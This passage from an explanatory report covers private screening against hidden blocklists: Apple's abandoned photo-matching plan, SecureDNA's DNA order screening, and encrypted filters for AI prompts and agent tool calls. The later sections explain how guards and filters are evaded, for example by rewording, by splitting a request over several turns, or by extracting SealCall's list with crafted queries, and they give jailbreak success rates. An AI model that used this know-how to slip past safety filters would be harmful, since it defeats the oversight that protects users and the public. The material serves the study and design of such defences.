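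Apple took a different approach in a system for matching users' photos against a hidden list. *The Apple PSI System* (Bhowmick, Boneh and colleagues, 2021) requires that nothing the server sends to the client depend on whether a photo matched, because otherwise a client could add test photos and watch for a change in the result. Apple could impose this rule because its system was meant to detect photos and report them later. A screening server can't follow it, because its refusal depends on whether the input matched.

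### Refusing without finding out

A designer can instead keep the result from the server, using a general method cryptographers call conditional disclosure of secrets. The server supplies a secret, and the client receives it only if the client's hidden input meets a condition. The server gets no output, so it doesn't learn whether the client received the secret.

A small case needs only oblivious linear evaluation, the tool behind the implicit check, with the roles reversed so that the server holds the lines. Work modulo 23 again, and suppose the only listed item is the number 9 and the secret is 5. The server draws a random multiplier other than zero, say 3. The client enters its number *x* and learns two values:

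- 3 × (*x* − 9)
- 5 × 3 × (*x* − 9)

A client with *x* = 7 first gets −6, which is 17 in this field, and then 5 × 17 = 85, which reduces to 16. Dividing the second value by the first gives the secret, 5. A client with *x* = 9 gets zero both times and learns nothing about the secret. The server cannot distinguish the two clients.

For a longer list, the server can split the secret into random numbers that add up to it and attach one to each entry. A client whose input matches any entry doesn't get that entry's number, so it can't work out the secret. This version assumes that the client enters the same *x* every time, and it blocks only exact matches. To block similar inputs too, the designer could use a garbled circuit that outputs the secret if the input passes and a random number if it doesn't.

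In the toy version, the two zeros show the client that its input is on the list. Programmable OPRFs can hide this for a while. *Multi-Party Private Set Operations from Predicative Zero-Sharing* explains that a client evaluating such a function can't tell whether its output is a value the server programmed or an ordinary pseudorandom one. A server could program random values for the listed inputs and accept only the ordinary outputs as valid passes.

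However, a useless value enforces a ban only if it makes a later step fail. Suppose a server bans weak passwords by programming a fixed random value for "123456". The client can encrypt its keys with that value at registration and get the same value back at every login, so the banned password still works. To enforce the ban, the server would have to return a different value each time, and the user would be locked out of a new account without knowing why. For an AI service, the value might be the key that decrypts the model's reply, so that a blocked client receives a reply it can't read.

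Silent refusal would prevent much of the exposure. In the example with a million requests, the check itself would reveal none of the 1,090 refused requests to the server. The list with one memo on it would no longer identify people who have the memo, but it would still stop them from using the service.

A client's behavior after a refusal may reveal the refusal to the provider. A client that receives an unreadable reply is likely to send a slightly different request, complain or leave. If most satisfied users ask a follow-up question within a minute, a sudden silence suggests a refusal. *Robust, privacy-preserving, transparent, and auditable on-device blocklisting* rejects a quick first filter because a later request, or its absence, would similarly show which items the client had. To hide a refusal completely, the client's software would have to carry on as if the request had succeeded,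 and the provider would pay to answer its dummy questions. Verdicts stored on the client's device can also be evidence, so the paper suggests deleting them immediately in case a user is forced to unlock the device and punished for what they show.

The server can't count its refusals, so it can't determine whether it is refusing 0.1% of innocent requests or 10%, or which blocklist entry is responsible. It also can't distinguish an innocent user refused by mistake from an attacker who has failed 50 times in a row.

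Retrying is more dangerous when the server doesn't see its refusals. In the earlier example, a file that slips past a random embedding key 5% of the time had a 64% chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts. A server that sees its refusals can close the account after three failures, which reduces the chance to 14%. A server that doesn't see them must limit every user to three checks in total to get the same protection, including users whose requests are all harmless.

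### Checking a list that users can't read

Even with silent refusal, whoever writes the list can ban whatever they like. Users would want some assurance about what is on it, but publishing it would make it easier to evade.

A dishonest operator could report matches that don't exist. *Credibility in Private Set Membership* (2023) presents protocols that prevent this in services that warn about stolen passwords, so the operator can't trick a user into changing a password that isn't on its list. The protocols don't address the harder problem of a real match with an item that should never have been listed.

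*Robust, privacy-preserving, transparent, and auditable on-device blocklisting* deals with this by separating the curators, who judge content, from the company that enforces the list, called the enforcer. Curators examine harmful items and sign a hash of each one. The enforcer chooses which signed hashes to use, for example only those signed by several curators. It raises each hash to a secret exponent, encrypts the signatures and sends the entire encrypted list to every client. To check an item, the client goes through the usual blind, evaluate and unblind steps with the enforcer and looks up the result in its own copy of the list. If the item is there, the client can decrypt the signatures and see who listed it.

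The enforcer also computes a hash of each version of the list and adds it to a public log. The log is a Merkle tree, a structure that combines hashes in pairs until only one, the root, remains. Changing an old entry would change the root, so the enforcer can't do it unnoticed. Each client hashes its own copy of the list and rejects the copy if the hash doesn't match the newest entry in the log.

Clients or outside witnesses then compare the roots they received. If the enforcer gives one person a special list, that person's root won't be consistent with everyone else's. Auditors can also check how often the list changes, which would reveal an enforcer that adds an entry for an hour and then removes it.

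Anyone can carry out these checks, but they show only that everyone has the same list. To ensure that the list is reasonable, the design relies on privileged auditors, who can see the original items and confirm that they are harmful. A user who disagrees with a match can also take it to a journalist or a court and use the signatures to prove who listed the item. This reveals that the user had the item, unless they find a way to complain anonymously.

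The storage, computation and bandwidth required are moderate. With one curator, an entry takes 98 bytes, of which 64 are the signature, so a million entries take about 98 MB on each device. With three curators, they would take 226 MB. A check takes less than 200 microseconds on a Pixel 6 Pro and 76 microseconds on the server, and sends 32 bytes in each direction. In a second version, the client stores nothing and uses homomorphic encryption to fetch the relevant part of the list without revealing which part. Each check then takes the server 1.4 seconds with about 870,000 entries.

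The design is a poor fit for stopping people who intend to misuse a service, because it recognises only exact copies and isn't meant to stop users who tamper with the blocking software. The log would be more useful in Half-Moon Cookie, where the server could publish a hash of its blocklist in the same way. The server would also have to prove that it used this list in every check. Because it embeds the list again under a new key each time, the proof would have to connect every new set of embeddings to the logged items. Zhang and colleagues don't provide such a proof.

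*Public Verification for Private Hash Matching* (Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer, 2023) presents three protocols for checking systems in which the service does learn about matches. The first lets outside groups certify that they approve the list. The second lets the service prove that a particular lawful item isn't on it. A newspaper worried about the leaked memo could ask for such a proof, but nobody can ask about an item they haven't thought of. The third ensures that users eventually find out about false matches. In the earlier example, the people who sent the 1,000 wrongly exposed requests would learn of the exposure, but too late to keep the requests private.

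Scheffler and colleagues describe these protocols as practical and compatible with existing matching systems. They also say that technology alone can't fully settle whether to trust the list or the software that uses it.

### Apple's plan to match photos

Apple faced both questions in August 2021, when it announced a plan to look for known images of child sexual abuse in users' iCloud uploads. The iPhone would compute a perceptual hash of each photo and upload an encrypted voucher with it. Apple could open the vouchers only if enough of an account's photos matched the list. Every iPhone would store the list in a form that users couldn't read.

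The matching step resembles conditional disclosure in the other direction, because the server can read the client's data only if there is a match. For example, suppose the group is the remainders modulo 23, Apple's secret exponent is 5, and one listed image hashes to 4. Apple publishes 4⁵, which is 12 modulo 23. It also raises 2, a fixed public element, to the same exponent and publishes the result, 9.

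A client whose photo also hashes to 4 draws two random exponents, say 3 and 2, and makes two calculations:

- 4³ × 2² leaves 3. The client sends this number.
- 12³ × 9² leaves 13. The client encrypts the voucher with this number as the key.

Apple raises the 3 it received to its secret exponent, 5. The result, 243, leaves a remainder of 13, which is the key, so Apple can open this layer of the voucher. If the client's photo had hashed to 9 instead, the client would have sent 9³ × 2², which leaves 18, and the key would still be 13. Apple would compute 18⁵, which leaves 3, so it couldn't open the layer. The client can't tell whether Apple was able to open it.

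A single match still didn't reveal the photo's data. The opened layer contained another encrypted package and one share of its key. Apple needed more shares than a set threshold to reconstruct that key. iDownloadBlog's *Apple offers another look at the security and privacy baked into CSAM* reported that the threshold would be 30 images. Until it had enough shares, Apple would learn which vouchers appeared to match but not what they contained. Clients would also upload some fake matches, so Apple couldn't be sure how many apparent matches were real.

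The threshold addressed the problem of false matches. If someone has 10,000 harmless photos and each has a 0.1% chance of a false match, about ten will match on average. If the matches were independent, the chance of more than 30 would be less than one in ten million. But they might not be, since people take many photos of the same scene. The method also depends on offenders having large collections, so it doesn't suit a provider worried about a single request for help with a pathogen.

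Apple tried to reassure users about the hidden list mainly through safeguards outside the cryptography. MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Security and Privacy of CSAM Detection System in New Document* (2021) quotes Apple's claim that users would not have to trust it or any other single entity. Every iPhone in the world would get the same software, and Apple would publish the root hash of the list so that users could compare it with the one on their phones. People would review flagged accounts before anyone reported them.

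According to Apple's description, which the blog Educated Guesswork quotes, Apple would also discard any hash that hadn't come from at least two child-safety organisations in countries with different governments. An auditor could verify this on Apple's premises. 9to5Mac reproduces Apple's explanation that the organisations wouldn't have to hand over their images or raw hashes for the audit, only a statement confirming which database they had sent.

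These measures addressed a weakness in the protocol. The published table had more slots than there were images on the list, and Apple was supposed to fill the spare ones with random values. Bhowmick and colleagues note that a dishonest server could instead fill them with values that match extra images, secretly enlarging the list. Users couldn't detect this because they couldn't tell a real entry from a random value. A third party who knew both the list and the table could certify that they matched, but Apple chose to rely on safeguards outside the protocol.

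Scheffler and colleagues say that the plan still drew widespread criticism for creating risks to security, privacy and free expression. Critics feared above all that a government would demand entries for political or religious material once the system was on everyone's phone. The two-country rule would stop one government acting alone through its own child-safety organisation, but not two governments that cooperated. A matching root hash would show that everyone had the same list, but not whether that list included political or religious material. Human reviewers might notice that a flagged image wasn't child abuse, but that would help only if Apple remained free to ignore the match.

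The perceptual hashes also drew criticism. *Robust, privacy-preserving, transparent, and auditable on-device blocklisting* cites several studies in which researchers made different images produce the same hash, which could get innocent people flagged, or changed an image slightly and got a very different hash, which could help offenders escape detection. The paper also gives Apple's protocol no credit for proving where entries came from, showing that everyone had the same list, or allowing audits. That is a fair description of the cryptographic protocol alone, though it seems harsh given the published root hash and the planned audits.

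Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022. In a 2023 letter to a child-safety group, it said it had done so because scanning for one kind of content could lead to mass surveillance, as its critics had argued from the start.

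## How are DNA orders screened without being read?

Apple dropped its plan, but SecureDNA, another private screening system, has been running since late 2022. It uses an OPRF to check orders for synthetic DNA against a secret list of hazards. A laboratory orders DNA by sending the sequence, written in the letters A, C, G and T, to a synthesis company, which makes the molecule and ships it. Some sequences come from viruses or toxins that could kill many people, so careful companies check each order before making it.

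Both the order and the list need protection. The order may describe an unfinished vaccine or an enzyme that a firm has spent years developing, and the firm won't want an outside screening service to see it. Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*, say that the list must stay secret because it is a guide to dangerous biology and would help people avoid detection.

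The synthesis company still reads the order, since it has to make the DNA. SecureDNA hides the order only from the service that checks it. Some laboratories make DNA on site with a benchtop machine, which can run the check itself, so the sequence doesn't have to leave the building.

### From order to verdict

The synthesis company is the client of the OPRF. The check has five steps:

1. **Cut.** The company's software cuts the order into short overlapping windows. The shortest are 30 letters long, and each starts one letter after the last, so an order of 1,000 letters contains 971 of them. The software also uses some longer windows and checks the proteins that the DNA would produce.
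2. **Blind.** It hashes and blinds each window separately, as in an ordinary OPRF.
3. **Evaluate.** It sends the blinded elements to several key servers, each of which applies its own share of the key.
4. **Look up.** It combines the replies, removes the blinding and sends the resulting keyed values to a separate database server. This server holds the keyed values of the hazards, which a curator obtained earlier from the same key servers.
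5. **Decide.** The database server tells the company whether any value matches. The company then accepts or refuses the order and tells the customer.

Splitting the key among several servers protects the list if someone breaks into one of them. In the earlier toy group, the key was 5 and exponents worked modulo 11. The line 5 + 4*x* has the key as its value at zero, and three key servers could hold its values at 1, 2 and 3 as their shares, which are 9, 2 and 6 modulo 11. Someone who steals one share learns nothing about the key, because a line through a single point can have any value at zero.

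Two shares are enough to apply the key. On any line, the height at 0 is twice the height at 1, minus the height at 2. The first server therefore uses 2 × 9 = 18, which is 7 modulo 11, and the second uses −2, which is 9. These exponents add up to 16, which is 5 modulo 11, the same as the key. The client sends both servers the blinded message from the first example, 18. The first returns 18⁷, which is 6 modulo 23, and the second returns 18⁹, which is 12. The client multiplies the replies to get 72, which is 3 modulo 23. This matches the reply from a single server with the whole key, even though no server ever had the whole key here.

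In a blocklisted OPRF, evaluation fails for a forbidden input, whereas in DNA screening it always succeeds, so even a dangerous window gets a keyed value. The company that knows the order then receives the verdict and can refuse to make the DNA, but the cryptography doesn't stop it from making the DNA anyway.

| Party | What it learns about orders | What it learns about the hazards |
|---|---|---|
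| Synthesis company | Everything | Whether its own orders match |
| Key server | How many windows each order has | How many entries the curator submits |
| Database server | Keyed values, and which of them match | Keyed values |
| Curator | Nothing | Everything |

The database server receives slightly more information than it needs to return a verdict. The same window always has the same keyed value, which reveals when two orders share a window, even if neither is dangerous. The server can't recover a window from its value without the key. But if its operator could also query the key servers, the operator could submit a guess at a customer's sequence and compare the result with recorded values. The privacy of orders therefore depends on keeping the database and key servers separate, as well as on the OPRF.

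### Finding variants by exact match

An OPRF gives similar inputs unrelated values, so the database server can recognise only exact matches. SecureDNA's curator therefore accounts for similar inputs when building the list, whereas Half-Moon Cookie measures distances during each check.

Gretton and colleagues describe the method in *Random adversarial threshold search enables automated DNA screening* (2024). The list contains windows from known hazards, together with variants that software predicts would still function. According to the MIT Media Lab, the software ranks these variants, and the curator removes any that match legitimate sequences in GenBank, a public database, then adds a random number of the rest. An outsider therefore can't tell which variants the list covers. Sherman and colleagues explain that the curator chooses a new selection whenever SecureDNA rebuilds the list.

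This makes the list much longer, but a lookup takes about the same time however long the list is. The drawback is that SecureDNA can miss a working variant that nobody predicted or selected.

Exact matching also makes accidental matches rare. There are 4³⁰ (about 1.15 × 10¹⁸) possible 30-letter windows. If the list had a billion of them, a random window would have about a 1 in 1.15 billion chance of matching, and a random 1,000-letter order would have less than a 1 in a million chance. Real DNA isn't random, though, and harmless organisms share many sequences with dangerous ones. Gretton and colleagues point out that ordinary similarity searches therefore raise false alarms that experts have to review.

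Removing the windows found in harmless organisms prevents most of these alarms without anyone looking at the order. SecureDNA's developers tested the system on 67 million letters of DNA made by companies in the United States, Europe and China, and they describe the remaining false alarms as random matches. However, the curator can only remove matches to harmless sequences that are public. A firm's unpublished sequence could still share a window with a hazard, so customers who order unpublished sequences have slightly less protection from false alarms.

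Wittmann and colleagues showed that screening by similarity missed some dangerous proteins that AI tools had redesigned (reviewed in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, 2026). They told the people responsible for screening about the problem, who then improved their tools. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* reports that the patched tools detected, on average, 97% of the redesigned sequences most likely to keep their function. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Horvitz (2026) tested four patched tools on shorter pieces. Two robustly detected pieces of only 50 letters without further changes, and upgrades improved the other two. Horvitz still calls for new approaches because the design tools are improving too.

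### Customers with permission

Some customers, such as laboratories that develop flu vaccines, have good reasons to order listed sequences. Without an exemption, they would be refused repeatedly, like the malware analyst in the earlier example. SecureDNA lets a biosafety officer at the customer's institution sign a certificate that names the sequences the customer may order. The customer sends the certificate and a one-time code from a security device with the order. The database server checks the code and reports to the company which matches the certificate covers.

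These customers give up some privacy because the company forwards the certificate to the database server, which can read which hazards the laboratory has permission to work with.

### Servers that cheat

The distributed OPRF described so far assumes that the key servers are semi-honest. A malicious server could return a wrong value, and a dangerous window would then match nothing in the database. *Efficient Maliciously Secure Oblivious Exponentiations* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to catch this. Ordinarily, each server would attach a zero-knowledge proof to its replies, which takes a lot of extra computation. In the paper's method, the client instead adds one element to each batch, chosen so that the client already knows the product of all the correct results.

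In the toy group, the client starts with a public pair, 2 and 2⁵, which is 9. It raises both to the same random power, say 4, and gets 16 and 6. The key therefore turns 16 into 6, and the client keeps this pair hidden from the servers. Suppose the client's two windows hash to 4 and 9. It includes a third element, 3, so that the product, 4 × 9 × 3 = 108, reduces to 16. It then blinds all three elements and sends them to the servers.

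The correct results are 12, 8 and 13. Their product is 1,248, which leaves the expected remainder of 6. If a malicious server had changed the 12 to a 13, the product would have been 1,352, which leaves a remainder of 18, and the client would have rejected the batch. The server can't plan two errors that cancel, because the client blinded each element with a different secret exponent. If the check fails, the client runs it on each server separately, finds the one that cheated and starts again without that server.

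The method needs every element in the batch to be different, so the client has to remove repeated windows first. Its security also depends on a new assumption about which computations are hard. Baum and colleagues give evidence for the assumption, and they also offer a slightly slower variant that doesn't need it. With five key servers and almost no network delay, they measured these times:

| Inputs | No protection | New check | Slower variant |
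|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 337 ms | 339 ms | 348 ms |
| 10,000 | 677 ms | 681 ms | 705 ms |
| 20,000 | 1,405 ms | 1,405 ms | 1,444 ms |

In all tests, the new check added at most about 1.4% and the variant less than 5%. A network delay of 100 ms raised the time for 5,000 inputs to about half a second, which hardly matters because the DNA is sent by post. SecureDNA now uses the protected protocol. Its developers also found that a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer the size of a bank card, could screen more than 100 DNA letters a second on each processor core, so screening inside a benchtop machine is plausible.

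The protocol protects against a malicious minority of key servers but assumes that the client is semi-honest. This assumption is reasonable for a synthesis company that wants to screen its orders. Sherman and colleagues note that a malicious company can make whatever it likes, which no screening protocol could prevent. A malicious database server could also give false answers. The developers have suggested running three copies of the database and accepting the majority answer, so that one corrupted copy would not change the result.

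Sherman and colleagues also found a weakness outside the OPRF. In version 1.0.8, the servers couldn't reliably verify which company was connecting to them. If a company connected to a corrupted server, that server could pose as the company and bypass the query limits that protect the list. The researchers rated the risk as low, and version 1.1.0 fixes the problem. That version also has an optional mode in which the database server signs its answer, so a company can later prove that it screened an order.

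SecureDNA's team told Sherman and colleagues that it relies mainly on monitoring to catch people who probe the list. It also considered the secrecy of the list less important than the privacy of orders, since most known hazards are already public. The researchers disagreed, and their argument is convincing for new hazards that few people know about and for the selection of variants, which works better if outsiders can't see it. They also observe that a much simpler design would be enough if the list didn't need to be secret.

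### Why DNA suits this kind of check

Every DNA order is a string of the same four letters, so every company's software can cut it into windows the same way and get identical inputs for the OPRF. The curator can also list variants letter by letter, but nobody can list every way to word a request in English.

A dangerous sequence usually has to resemble a known one closely, because most changes to a working gene do nothing useful or break it. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* points out that similarity screening depends on this resemblance. *Beyond sequence similarity* says current tools can rule out only known hazards and their close variants. As AI tools get better at designing proteins that look unlike anything in nature, dangerous sequences will less often have to resemble known ones, and every check that relies on a list, including a private one,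 will become less reliable.

Specialists can also largely agree on what belongs on the list. Governments publish lists of controlled pathogens and toxins, and SecureDNA's curators start from these. The curators can test a proposed entry against public databases of harmless DNA before it affects any customers.

Finally, the company can withhold the DNA itself, which someone who already knows a dangerous sequence still needs. IFP's *How to secure the DNA supply chain* calls synthetic DNA the most effective chokepoint in the biological threat chain, partly because few companies can make complex genes. IFP estimates that about 80% of commercial suppliers would have to screen their orders to reduce the risk meaningfully. According to RAND's *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, outsiders can identify screening at only a small fraction of the more than 700 known suppliers,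 although others may screen without saying so.

The United States moved to close part of this gap on 5 November 2026. The Chinese news report *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) explains that federally funded researchers will have to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines from approved suppliers, which must verify customers and screen orders of 50 letters or more. The rules take effect in stages over 340 days. They don't cover researchers without federal money, and NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress should extend screening to them.

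## Can misuse of an AI model be written down as a blocklist?

SecureDNA can check orders against a list because a dangerous sequence is dangerous whoever orders it. Some rules for an AI model could work the same way. An exact-match rule forbids one piece of data, such as a known file or the password "123456". A near-match rule also forbids close variants, such as a known piece of malware with a few bytes changed. But most rules against misuse forbid helping someone do harm, and people can ask for that help in any words, so applying these rules requires judging what a request means.

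Suppose a school gives its teachers and pupils a chatbot that must not do pupils' homework, and three requests arrive:

| Sender | Request |
|---|---|
| Ann, a pupil | "Write a 500-word essay on Macbeth that I can hand in tomorrow." |
| Ben, a teacher | "Write a 500-word essay on Macbeth that I can hand out tomorrow." |
| Cara, a pupil | "My teacher wants five paragraphs about Shakespeare's Scottish play by morning. Please do them for me." |

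Ann's and Ben's requests share eleven of their twelve words, but Ann wants to pass off the essay as her own and Ben wants to show his class an example. Cara wants the same thing as Ann but uses none of her words. If the school puts Ann's request on a blocklist and measures distance by how many words must change, Ben's request is at distance 1 and Cara's is much further away. Any threshold that blocks Cara's request also blocks Ben's. The school could list Cara's request separately, but it would then need an entry for every way of asking.

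Near matching works better for malware and DNA, where a variant that still functions usually stays close to the original.

An embedding that reflects meaning would help with Cara. A neural network trained on a lot of text would probably place "Macbeth" near "Shakespeare's Scottish play". But it would also place Ann's request near Ben's, since they ask for the same essay. Imagine an embedding with only two numbers, one for the subject of a request and one for its purpose:

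| Sender | Subject | Purpose | Distance from Ann |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Ben | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Cara | 6 | 1 | 2 |

Ben is still closer to Ann than Cara is. A trained classifier can do better with the same numbers, because it learns how much weight to give each number from examples of allowed and forbidden requests. Here it could ignore the subject and refuse any request whose number for purpose is above 0.5, whereas the distance gives both numbers equal weight. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, and no single one cleanly records the purpose, so classification is harder than in this example.

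Sometimes the purpose isn't in the text. If Ann and Ben had both written "Write a 500-word essay on Macbeth", no filter could have told them apart by their words.

In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) built a test around this difficulty. Each of its 115 sets contains a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious version of one task, plus four paraphrases of the ambiguous version. They gave the prompts to 20 language models, including GPT-5.4, and scored the answers. Some models that were about equally safe on average differed considerably in how often they handled all three versions of a task safely. Slightly rewording an ambiguous prompt could also make an answer unsafe. Newer models may do better, but these models could read every word of the prompts, which a private screening server can't.

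Refusing is also not always the best response to an ambiguous prompt. When models gave some help, their answers were much less likely to be unsafe if they first turned the request into a safer task. A check that can only pass or refuse a request can't make this change.

### SealCall

In October 2026, Luo, Ma and colleagues presented SealCall in *When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks*. SealCall comes closest to encrypted similarity screening for AI, though it checks an AI agent's actions instead of people's requests to a model. An agent is a model that can use tools such as email and files. It uses a tool by producing a tool call, a structured instruction such as "send this message to this address".

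Luo and colleagues give the example of an office agent that may read internal price lists but should send a customer only the public quotation. An outside security company could check each email before the agent sends it. To do so, the company would need to know the user's instructions, the recipient, the message and where its contents came from, and the user may not want to share all this. SealCall lets the company do the check on encrypted data, in four steps:

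1. **Represent.** A program on the user's side, the controller, gathers the task, the proposed call and the relevant history. It turns them into an embedding of 128 or 256 numbers, which reflects both the text and facts such as which tool the agent wants to use.
2. **Encrypt.** The controller encrypts the embedding with CKKS, a form of homomorphic encryption for approximate arithmetic, and sends it to the company's server.
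3. **Compare.** The server holds encrypted embeddings of unsafe calls. It computes how similar the new call is to each of them, without decrypting anything.
4. **Decide.** The controller decrypts the similarities and blocks the call if the highest one reaches a threshold. Otherwise it releases the call, after checking that nothing has changed in the meantime.

To compute a similarity, the server multiplies the two embeddings number by number and adds up the products. Suppose the proposed call has the embedding (0.6, 0.8) and the list contains (0.8, 0.6) and (1, 0). The similarities are 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 and 0.6 + 0 = 0.6. With a threshold of 0.9, the controller blocks the call. Every embedding has length 1, so the distance *d* between two of them satisfies

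*d*² = 2 − 2 × similarity.

The most similar example is therefore also the nearest one, and the rule is the same as for a blocklist with a distance threshold.

Luo and colleagues tested SealCall on 1,252 proposed calls from two public collections of agent tasks, with 535 unsafe calls and 717 safe ones. They kept related tasks together when they divided the data, so SealCall couldn't do well just by recognising a task from its training. Its mean F1 was 0.840. F1 combines precision, the share of blocked calls that really are unsafe, with recall, the share of unsafe calls that the filter blocks:

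F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A perfect filter has an F1 of 1. The published figures correspond to blocking about 445 of the unsafe calls and 80 of the safe ones, which gives a precision of 85% (445 ÷ 525) and a recall of 83%.

F1 also depends on how common unsafe calls are, and they made up 43% of this test. If only 100 of 10,000 calls were unsafe, the same filter would block about 83 of them along with 1,109 safe ones. Its precision would drop to 7% and its F1 to 0.13.

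The encryption did not reduce accuracy. CKKS introduces small errors, which could change a decision if a score were very close to the threshold. Luo and colleagues compared encrypted and plain decisions in 760 records, and the decisions matched every time. SealCall's own similarity scoring produced 502 of these records, and alternatives to it produced the rest. No score was off by more than about 0.00001.

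Scoring one call against 16 unsafe examples took an average of 0.176 seconds on a single processor thread, compared with about 19 millionths of a second without encryption. Preparing the embedding brought the total to 0.663 seconds, not counting network delays. This would be acceptable for many agents, but if scoring time grew in proportion to the list, scoring a call against 10,000 examples would take nearly two minutes.

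A longer list may not be the best way to improve SealCall anyway. Luo and colleagues gave the same calls to several other methods. The middle columns below use a threshold meant to block 10% of safe calls, and the F1 column uses one chosen to maximise F1:

| Method | Unsafe calls blocked | Safe calls blocked | F1 | Encrypted scoring time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity without SealCall's training | 54.0% | 13.7% | 0.666 | Not given |
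| SealCall | 82.3% | 15.3% | 0.840 | 0.176 s |
| Logistic regression | 93.6% | 11.0% | 0.913 | 0.043 s |
| Support vector machine | 94.8% | 13.7% | 0.905 | 15.3 s |

Plain similarity missed almost half of the unsafe calls. SealCall did better because its developers trained the embedding to bring unsafe calls close to the unsafe examples. Logistic regression, a simple classifier that multiplies each number in an embedding by a learned weight and adds the results, did better still. It was also faster, because the server compares the call with one set of weights instead of 16 examples. The main advantage of a list is that the user can see which example a blocked call resembled.

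None of these methods could reliably judge purpose. Luo and colleagues invented 80 situations, each with a safe and an unsafe version, and worded each version two ways. The proposed call and its history stayed the same within a situation, while the task text changed who should receive something, what it was for, whose instructions counted or what had to happen first. A filter that guessed at random would get all four cases right in about five of the 80 situations. SealCall and the trained classifiers did not get all four right in any situation, because they usually gave the safe and unsafe versions the same verdict. A program written for these particular sentences got every case right, so the text did contain the information needed.

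SealCall performed much better when only the wording changed. Its F1 stayed at about 0.79 when an AI model rephrased 100 tasks in two ways. Like the embedding in the Macbeth example, it could recognise Cara's request but could not distinguish Ann's from Ben's.

### Who is the suspect?

SealCall can't screen requests from people who want to misuse a model, because it relies on the user to run the controller honestly. The controller computes the embedding, holds the decryption key and enforces the verdict, which the server never sees. This suits a user who fears that a malicious web page will trick their agent into leaking files, since that user has no reason to tamper with the controller.

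A user with harmful intentions could encrypt the embedding of a harmless call, and the server couldn't detect it. They could also submit the real embedding and ignore the verdict, or use queries to extract the blocklist. If the controller sends an embedding with a 1 in the first position and zeros elsewhere, each similarity equals the first number in a listed example's embedding. With 256 such queries, it could recover every example in full. Luo and colleagues acknowledge this but accept it because they trust the controller. Half-Moon Cookie uses a garbled circuit because its designers don't trust the client to compute its own embedding.

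*HE-Guardrail* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also treats the user as the one who might misuse the model. The provider runs the model and a guard (a filter for harmful requests) on the user's encrypted prompt, then combines the results so that the user can decrypt either the model's answer or a refusal. The provider doesn't learn which one the user gets.

### Distance filters and trained classifiers

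Even if the user couldn't cheat, the filter would still have to recognise a harmful prompt. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) describes how to do this with a list of known bad prompts. The provider stores their embeddings and flags any new prompt that is too similar to one of them. It adjusts the similarity threshold to get an acceptable number of false alarms and adds new bad prompts to the list as they appear. The paper presents catching paraphrases as an advantage of this method.

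Tests on prompts similar to the training data support this to some extent. *Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of classifying the same embeddings. Classifying each prompt by its five nearest neighbors among 26,000 training examples caught 86.0% of harmful prompts, while logistic regression caught 94.7% and the best classifier 95.9%. Part of this gap may be due to stricter settings for the nearest-neighbor method, since it also had the highest precision. Half of its examples were harmless, which gave it an advantage over a blocklist of only harmful ones.

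Ahmed and colleagues report a false alarm rate of 5.4% for logistic regression, meaning that it flagged about one in 20 harmless prompts, though their precision figure suggests a somewhat higher rate. The 5.4% figure is an average, not the worst-case false reject rate defined earlier.

Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, made a fairer comparison by giving every filter the same number of false alarms. They tested 15 language models with 2,248 prompts whose wording made harmful requests look harmless or the reverse. For each model, they set the filters' thresholds so that each filter flagged as many harmless prompts as the model itself refused, typically about 4.5%. The typical results were:

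| Filter | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|
| Latent Guard, which compares a prompt with average harmful and harmless examples | 24.1% |
| Linear classifier trained on the same kind of data as Latent Guard | 31.5% |
| Logistic regression on sentence embeddings | 32.7% |
| Small neural network on sentence embeddings | 34.9% |
| Llama Guard 3, a language model trained to classify prompts | 39.5% |

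Latent Guard and the linear classifier both use a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a prompt. Learning the weights made the classifier clearly better than the comparison with averages. Llama Guard 3 beat the embedding classifiers by less than one might expect from a model with eight billion parameters. All these filters had been nearly perfect on familiar prompts, so a high score on a standard test is weak evidence that a filter can handle unfamiliar wording.

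*kNNGuard* (Abdelfattah, Nasiri and Garraghan, 2026) provides the best evidence for comparing prompts with a short list. Its filter needs only 50 allowed and 50 forbidden example prompts for each subject. Across six subjects, its F1 was as good as or better than that of leading trained guards. The filter compares a language model's activations as well as sentence embeddings, so this result does not necessarily contradict those above.

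Ronchetti (2026), in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, tested sentence embeddings and activations separately. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a random forbidden input scores higher than a random allowed one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. On long prompts, the embeddings recognised harmful content fairly well, with AUROCs between 0.79 and 0.90. But they stayed close to 0.5 at spotting answers that a given passage didn't support, even when the text was short. The activations scored above 0.99 on this second task with short passages.

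The difference is that kNNGuard measures distances only after the language model has processed the passage, the question, the answer and an instruction describing the rule, so much of the judging has already happened. A private version would have to run that language model on the hidden prompt, which takes much more computation than comparing a few embeddings. It would also need suitable examples, because the activations' score fell to about 0.56 for long passages when the list contained only short ones.

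Min and colleagues did run such filters on encrypted prompts. They tested Llama Guard 3 and two guards that compare signals inside the model with stored references, JBShield and GradSafe. The prompts included attempts to get around a model's safety training, along with 1,805 harmless ones:

| Guard | Attacks flagged, on average | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 61.3% | 1.83% |
| JBShield | 23.0% | 0.06% |
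| GradSafe | 37.7% | 0.17% |

The thresholds weren't matched here, so the two reference-based guards may just have had stricter thresholds for flagging prompts. Still, both gave little protection. Without a guard, 11.0% of attacks got a harmful answer. Llama Guard 3 reduced this to 7.1% and GradSafe to 10.8%, while JBShield made no difference. Rewording a request or splitting it into several weakens any filter that checks requests one at a time, and all three guards let through more than 98% of the attacks spread over several turns.

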